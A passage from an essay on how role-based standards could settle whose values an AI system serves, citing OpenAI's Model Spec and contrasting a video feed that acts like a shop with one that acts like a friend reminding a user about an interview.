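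Standards based on roles would make the value judgement explicit, but people would still have to agree on it. The people negotiating a standard have their own preferences, so the problems of combining rankings can return. Agreement should be easier when a role already has settled duties, because people with very different tastes may still agree on what an interview coach owes a client. OpenAI's Model Spec already works partly this way for a general assistant, since it sets limits and, within them, treats a user's instructions as evidence of what she values. A video feed is a harder case because it has no established role. Joan might reasonably expect it to act like a shop, which sells her whatever she picks, or like a friend, who would remind her about the interview.
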